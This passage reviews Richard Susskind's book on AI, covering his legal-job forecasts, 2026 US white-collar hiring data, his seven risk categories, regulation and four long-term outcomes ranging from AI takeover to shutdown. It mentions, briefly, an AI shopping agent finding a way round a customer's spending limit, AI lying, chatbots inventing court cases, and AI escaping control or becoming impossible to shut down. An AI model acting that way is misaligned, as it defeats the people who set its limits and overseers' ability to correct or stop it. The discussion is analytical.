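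Susskind told the American Arbitration Association that generative AI came far more quickly than he and others had anticipated. Since the transformation of legal work is late even though the tools arrived early, his mistake must have been about how lawyers and clients would respond. He accepts part of this. On Axiom's podcast, he said that if he had made a fundamental mistake, it was expecting companies' in-house lawyers to push law firms much harder to use technology.

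According to Legal Futures, an article he wrote with Neville Eisenberg, a former senior partner of a large law firm, concedes that "lawyers are needed for all legal jobs", because even a matter worth little money can raise a difficult legal question. This is hard to reconcile with software that lets clients manage without a lawyer, unless AI can now recognise and answer those questions.

Susskind has reasonable defences against the charge that he keeps predicting the end of lawyers. The title of his 2008 book has a question mark. In 2016 he said the 2020s would bring "redeployment not unemployment", so a rising number of lawyers does not contradict him. But he also predicted that their jobs would change, and he now expects most of them to spend the next few years doing their old jobs faster.

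His other defence is that people can take a long time to adopt a technology that already works. An Axiom executive told him that machines had been better than people at finding knives and guns in airport luggage for over a decade, but that people were still checking the machines' work. Susskind says that of the professions he and his son have studied, only the clergy adopt technology more slowly than lawyers. An Axiom survey found organisations where as few as 20 per cent of the legal team used the AI tools they had been given.

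This explains the delay so far well, but it could also explain away any future delay, so it needs a limit. Suppose that by 2035 reliable software can settle the kitchen dispute for a tenth of a solicitor's fee, the law allows it, and most people have heard of it. If they still go to solicitors, Susskind will have been wrong about what clients want, the basis of his argument. If no such software exists, the AI companies' leaders will have been wrong, and the *Times* forecast will not have been tested. It would be better to count the wills, contracts and small claims people complete without a lawyer than to count lawyers, since some of them may be building the software.

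### Professional jobs in 2026

Susskind's short-term forecast is easier to check. If AI is mainly making professionals more productive, employers should need fewer juniors, but there should be no mass layoffs. The American figures for 2026 roughly fit this forecast, although they cover white-collar work in general and so are weak evidence about lawyers.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements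 for entry-level posts was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

The difference between industries is the best evidence here that AI played a part. The figure of 1.5 million is weaker evidence, because it depends on the assumption that the old trend would otherwise have continued. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. These could have affected the same industries, since technology companies hired heavily in the boom and were also quick to adopt AI.

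Layoffs have been much smaller. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, where the Burning Glass researchers think most of the effect is. It also relies on companies to give the true reason. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas separately counted 38,579 job cuts that employers blamed on AI in May 2026, but only 1,265 in October. Since AI did not become less capable between those months, the number must depend heavily on what companies choose to announce.

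*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects this pattern of little hiring and little firing to last another year. Some signs already point away from a steady decline. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that vacancies rose in October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two of the fields that seem most exposed to AI. Those vacancies still have to be filled, and American employers' hiring rate did not change that month. But if they turn into jobs for new graduates while the firms go on using more AI, interest rates and the end of the boom will look like the better explanation for the missing workers.

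## The risks, the long-term outcomes and the reviewers' verdicts

Unemployment is only one of the harms Susskind thinks AI could cause. In chapter eight, "Categories of risk", he sorts them into seven groups, which he described to Marr as a "mountain range of threats". The definitions below follow Mlčáková.

| Risk | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existential | The end of humanity or the collapse of its social structures | Autonomous weapons escape control and kill everyone |
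| Catastrophe | Disastrous loss of life, injury or damage | Terrorists use AI to black out a country in midwinter |
| Political | Threats to democracy and freedom, and too much power in too few hands | A state tracks its critics by camera and phone |
| Socio-economic | Unemployment, unequal access to AI, a wider gap between rich and poor | Driverless vehicles put lorry and taxi drivers out of work |
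| Unreliability | Errors and, above all, bias | A recruitment program marks down applicants from poor districts |
| Reliance | Growing dependence on AI | Doctors who leave every scan to software can't read one when it fails |
| Inaction | Failing to use AI where it would help | A hospital turns down a tool that would have found a patient's tumour |

Among the risks Susskind describes, Publishers Weekly picks out "relentless surveillance". Gibb (2025), in *Controlling AI is the great challenge of our age*, reports that Susskind expects driverless cars to have "colossal consequences" for a tenth of the labour force. Susskind illustrates the risk of dependence with E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which people leave everything to a machine and die when it breaks down.

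The categories overlap because some describe how bad a harm is, others which part of life it affects, and others how it comes about. Hospital software that misreads scans is an example of unreliability, but also of reliance if doctors have stopped checking its results, and of catastrophe if enough patients die. Mlčáková puts bias under unreliability, while Lawson puts it under socio-economic risks, and the recruitment program could go in either. Lyu mentions psychological risks, such as confusion about identity, which neither of them lists. The overlap hardly matters for a checklist, since noticing a danger twice is better than missing it.

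The risk of inaction differs from the others because caution makes it worse. "Risk aversion brings its own risks," Susskind writes, in a passage that a Goodreads reviewer quotes. This risk is also the easiest to overlook. For example, patients harmed by the lack of a good cancer test usually never find out, so they can't complain as patients harmed by a bad test can.

### Likelihood, severity and timing

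Susskind suggests judging any risk by how likely it is, how severe it would be and when it would happen. For example, a chatbot that invents a court case for a lawyer rates very differently from an AI that wipes out humanity.

Chatbots already invent legal cases, so this risk is immediate and close to certain. The harm is usually modest. The judge can't find the case and reprimands the lawyer, whose firm then makes everyone check their references. Susskind thinks human extinction is unlikely, and nobody knows when it might happen, but no harm could be more severe. Nobody could learn from it afterwards, so people would have to take precautions without ever having seen it happen.

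The law firm's method of multiplying the chance of a loss by its size works badly for extinction, because nobody can measure the chance. If AI has a one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll is eight million deaths. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000. Both chances are invented, and the result depends heavily on which one is guessed.

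When to start on a precaution depends on how long it takes as well as how far away the danger is. A law firm can guard against cases invented by AI in an afternoon. But if a treaty takes ten years to negotiate and the danger is twelve years away, governments have two years to start.

Susskind could usefully have added a fourth test, whether people could undo the harm. A firm can reinstate an applicant its software wrongly rejected, but citizens may not be able to vote out a ruler who has used AI to find and silence every opponent, even if few people died in the takeover.

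### Unlikely, but "plain daft" to dismiss

According to Gibb, Susskind thinks that AI could destroy humanity, as a weapon or by accident, but probably won't. He still calls it "either disingenuous or plain daft" to dismiss talk of existential risk. These views are consistent, because an unlikely disaster can still be worth guarding against.

Susskind has become more worried over time. Morrison notes that he admits he once rather overlooked the risks of AI, and in the book he says he is now "sometimes even scared". But Gibb reports that he believes the genie is only half out of the bottle and that computers are still within our control. The JC's *Does the brave new world of AI utterly baffle you?* (2025) finds a less comforting view in the same book, that "we're fooling ourselves if we imagine we are still in the driving seat". It attributes this view to many experts, and says Susskind himself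 thinks we have a decade to keep AI under control.

### An army of experts

Susskind sets out his remedies in chapter nine, "Harnessing AI". He wants "an army" of the best economists, sociologists, lawyers, business people and policymakers to take on the work, in an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. He does not want to leave it to technologists because, he told Marr, their experience of ethics, lawmaking and policy is "likely to be minimal". His model, according to The JC, is the Oxford Internet Institute, which he helped to set up in 2001 with considerable funding from the computing pioneer Stephanie Shirley.

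Apollo had a goal anyone could recognise, to put a man on the moon and bring him home, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI. Susskind knows this, and says we must first settle what we want and then find the most effective way to get it. But experts are much more useful for the second step than the first. Suppose the police want face-recognition cameras in railway stations. An economist can estimate the cost and a lawyer can say whether the cameras are legal, but neither has special authority on how much privacy an arrest is worth, which is normally a question for voters.

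Another Goodreads reader wanted Susskind to say which dangers to tackle first, instead of only calling for a task force. The complaint is fair, because he could have ranked the dangers using his own three tests.

Besides planning now for AGI, Susskind wants developers to build ethics, regulation and limits into AI systems themselves. The American lawyer Lawrence Lessig, whose *Code* the book cites, similarly argued that software can govern what people do much as law does. How well this works depends on where the limit is. If a customer tells an AI shopping agent not to spend more than £500, the agent may misunderstand the instruction or find a way round it. If the bank puts a £500 limit on the card, the limit doesn't depend on what the agent understands. Limits of the second kind are more dependable, but there is no equivalent for preventing an AI system from lying.

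### Laws in weeks

Regulation gives Susskind more trouble than his other remedies. He wants legislatures to be able to make laws "in weeks rather than years", as Botsford reports, and he wants a new form of legal personality that gives AI systems their own rights and duties. Companies are already legal persons, but they have money, and an AI system may have none. If an AI adviser with no money loses a customer's savings and is itself the responsible party, the customer can sue it but won't recover anything. The law would have to require insurance or keep the firm that deployed the system liable.

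Susskind also lists many ways regulation can go wrong. Mlčáková reports that he warns against rushing to regulate, using the word "regulation" loosely, drawing rules too narrowly or too broadly, and limiting the debate to what is technically possible today.

The European Union's AI Act illustrates the difficulty. Under Article 51(2), which Susskind cites, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That number made sense for the models of the time. But if a developer learns to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, that model could fall below the threshold and still be just as dangerous. The European Commission can change the number without a new Act, which is a step towards the speed that Susskind wants.

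Susskind asks for laws in weeks but also complains of a rush to regulate. These positions are compatible if legislators take their time over the principles and let a regulator update the details quickly. But opponents have less time to find the mistakes in a rule made in three weeks, and a government that can make rules so quickly has more power, which is one of the dangers on his own list.

He is also reluctant to say what the rules should be. Gibb notes, for example, that Susskind doesn't say where to draw the line on copyright, though Britain's artists and publishers were campaigning on it when the book appeared.

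### The great schism

In the last chapter, "The great schism", Susskind considers what may happen once AI has surpassed us. Lyu explains the title as a possible parting of the ways between biological and artificial intelligence. Mlčáková lists four outcomes:

- AI takes over completely.
- Humans merge with AI.
- Humans and AI stay physically separate but live in a joint enterprise, with AI as the dominant partner.
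- Humans shut AI down, which Susskind considers unworkable.

The joint enterprise is the hardest outcome to picture. AI might run the economy, the courts and the power grid, while people live comfortably and can object to its decisions but not overrule them. A Goodreads reviewer dreads humanity becoming "a pet" to an enormously capable program.

There are good reasons to doubt that a shutdown would work. A government can switch off the computers in its own country but not those of its rivals, and once hospitals and banks depend on AI, switching it off would itself be a catastrophe. Declining to build more powerful systems would be easier than switching off the existing ones. Susskind complained to Marr that "a very small number" of private organisations control the data, chips and processing power. He rightly counts this as a fundamental risk, but it also means governments would have only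 a few companies to restrain.

None of the four outcomes is a future in which AI surpasses us and people remain in charge. This makes the choice Susskind offers near the end of the chapter, between defending the primacy of humans and defending that of AI, harder than it looks. AI dominates two of the outcomes and Susskind has ruled out a third, so readers who choose humans are left with the merger, if the merged beings still count as human, or with stopping AI before it surpasses us. Susskind seems to leave room for stopping it. In a passage Lawson quotes, he guesses that people have ten years or more to choose a future for humanity and enforce their choice by law, if necessary "emphatically and pre-emptively".

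The case for choosing AI starts from the AI evolution hypothesis, that humanity's role may be to create a greater intelligence. If intelligence matters most in the universe, holding back a greater one for the sake of our own species seems parochial, like saying that earlier apes were entitled to prevent humans from evolving.

But intelligence may not be what matters most. Someone who values happiness, love or curiosity will want to know whether the machines feel anything. If they don't, a galaxy full of them could solve every problem in physics without any of them enjoying it. Susskind leaves the question open. He thinks it misleading to compare machine consciousness with ours and proposes the term "quasi-consciousness". The term helps less here than it did with the comforting chatbot, because the case for handing the future to machines for their own sake depends on whether they feel anything.

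Susskind ends on humanity's side. Gibb reports that he wants us to "shout loudly" for its future, and Mlčáková says his closing message is to support AI while protecting future human beings and everything wonderful on Earth. The Goodreads reviewer who dreads becoming a pet doubts that people are in any mood to agree on this. They may never face it as a single choice. If every hospital, bank and ministry separately lets AI overrule its staff, AI will have primacy without a vote.

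### What the reviewers dispute

Reviewers disagree on whether the book is reassuring. Botsford, who found it "darker around the edges" than Susskind's earlier work, asked, "Where has Reassuring Richard gone?" The JC called it "rather terrifying", and one Goodreads reader called it the saddest book they had ever read. But Scottish Legal News ran the headline "Susskind cautiously optimistic on the impact of AI", and another Goodreads reader suspected Susskind of naive faith in markets and legislators.

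How moderate the book seems depends largely on what people compare it with. Botsford compared it with Susskind's cheerful books about lawyers. Stephen Marche reviewed it for the *New York Times* on 27 August 2025 together with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and *The AI Con*, by Bender and Hanna, who regard AI as a colossal scam. Almost any book would seem moderate beside those two. Simanaitis, in *A.I. Primers*, quotes Marche's verdict that Susskind's book is "one of the best" general guides, "filled with real insight and common sense", and avoids both fear-mongering and casual dismissal.

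Gibb likewise finds Susskind "neither an ardent AI apologist nor a neo-Luddite". Cross gave the book four stars out of five and said it may be Susskind's best yet, at least for general readers. Cross also values outcome-thinking as a way of "intelligently balancing" risks and benefits.

The book's balance does not satisfy everyone, including some who admire it. Marche called Susskind "honest and clear" but found those qualities "deeply unsatisfying" at this point in AI's history, because Susskind's most perceptive point is that we don't know much. Lawson is content with a book of questions rather than answers. A Goodreads reader thought the book good overall but a little too shallow, and couldn't think of anyone to recommend it to.

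Janet Abbate's review in the journal *Metascience*, "How not to think of AI", is much harsher. In the closing paragraph, which Naughton quotes with approval, Abbate calls the book "full of contradictions". She says Susskind distrusts the technology industry but admires it, and knows AI's shortcomings but accepts its promise to "save humanity". In her view, he leaves "little room for human agency" and seriously considers only one form of human oversight, regulation, about which he is deeply ambivalent.

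Some of this is too strong. Susskind also proposes limits built into AI systems, which would be a form of oversight and a change in design. He gives human decisions a great deal of weight when he says that our future will "depend largely on how we react over the next few years". One can also admire an industry's products while distrusting its owners, though this is harder for Susskind because he relies on those owners for his forecasts of AGI.

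Abbate is more convincing about who gets to decide. Susskind's remedies mainly give roles to experts, legislators and developers. Apart from advice to speak out, they offer little to a nurse whose hospital is about to install a diagnostic system, or to a town that doesn't want a data centre.

Abbate also complains that Susskind never asks readers to imagine AI controlled by anything but "giant, unaccountable corporations". He does see the problem. He described the concentration of power to Marr as "a fundamental question of political philosophy", and he refers readers to *The Digital Republic*, in which his son Jamie Susskind calls for "digital republicanism" to replace today's "market individualism". But asking how society should share the wealth from AI is different from proposing that someone else should own it. Susskind would have answered Abbate better by proposing a publicly owned computing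 centre, or a law giving employees a vote on the systems they work with, than by proposing another committee of experts.
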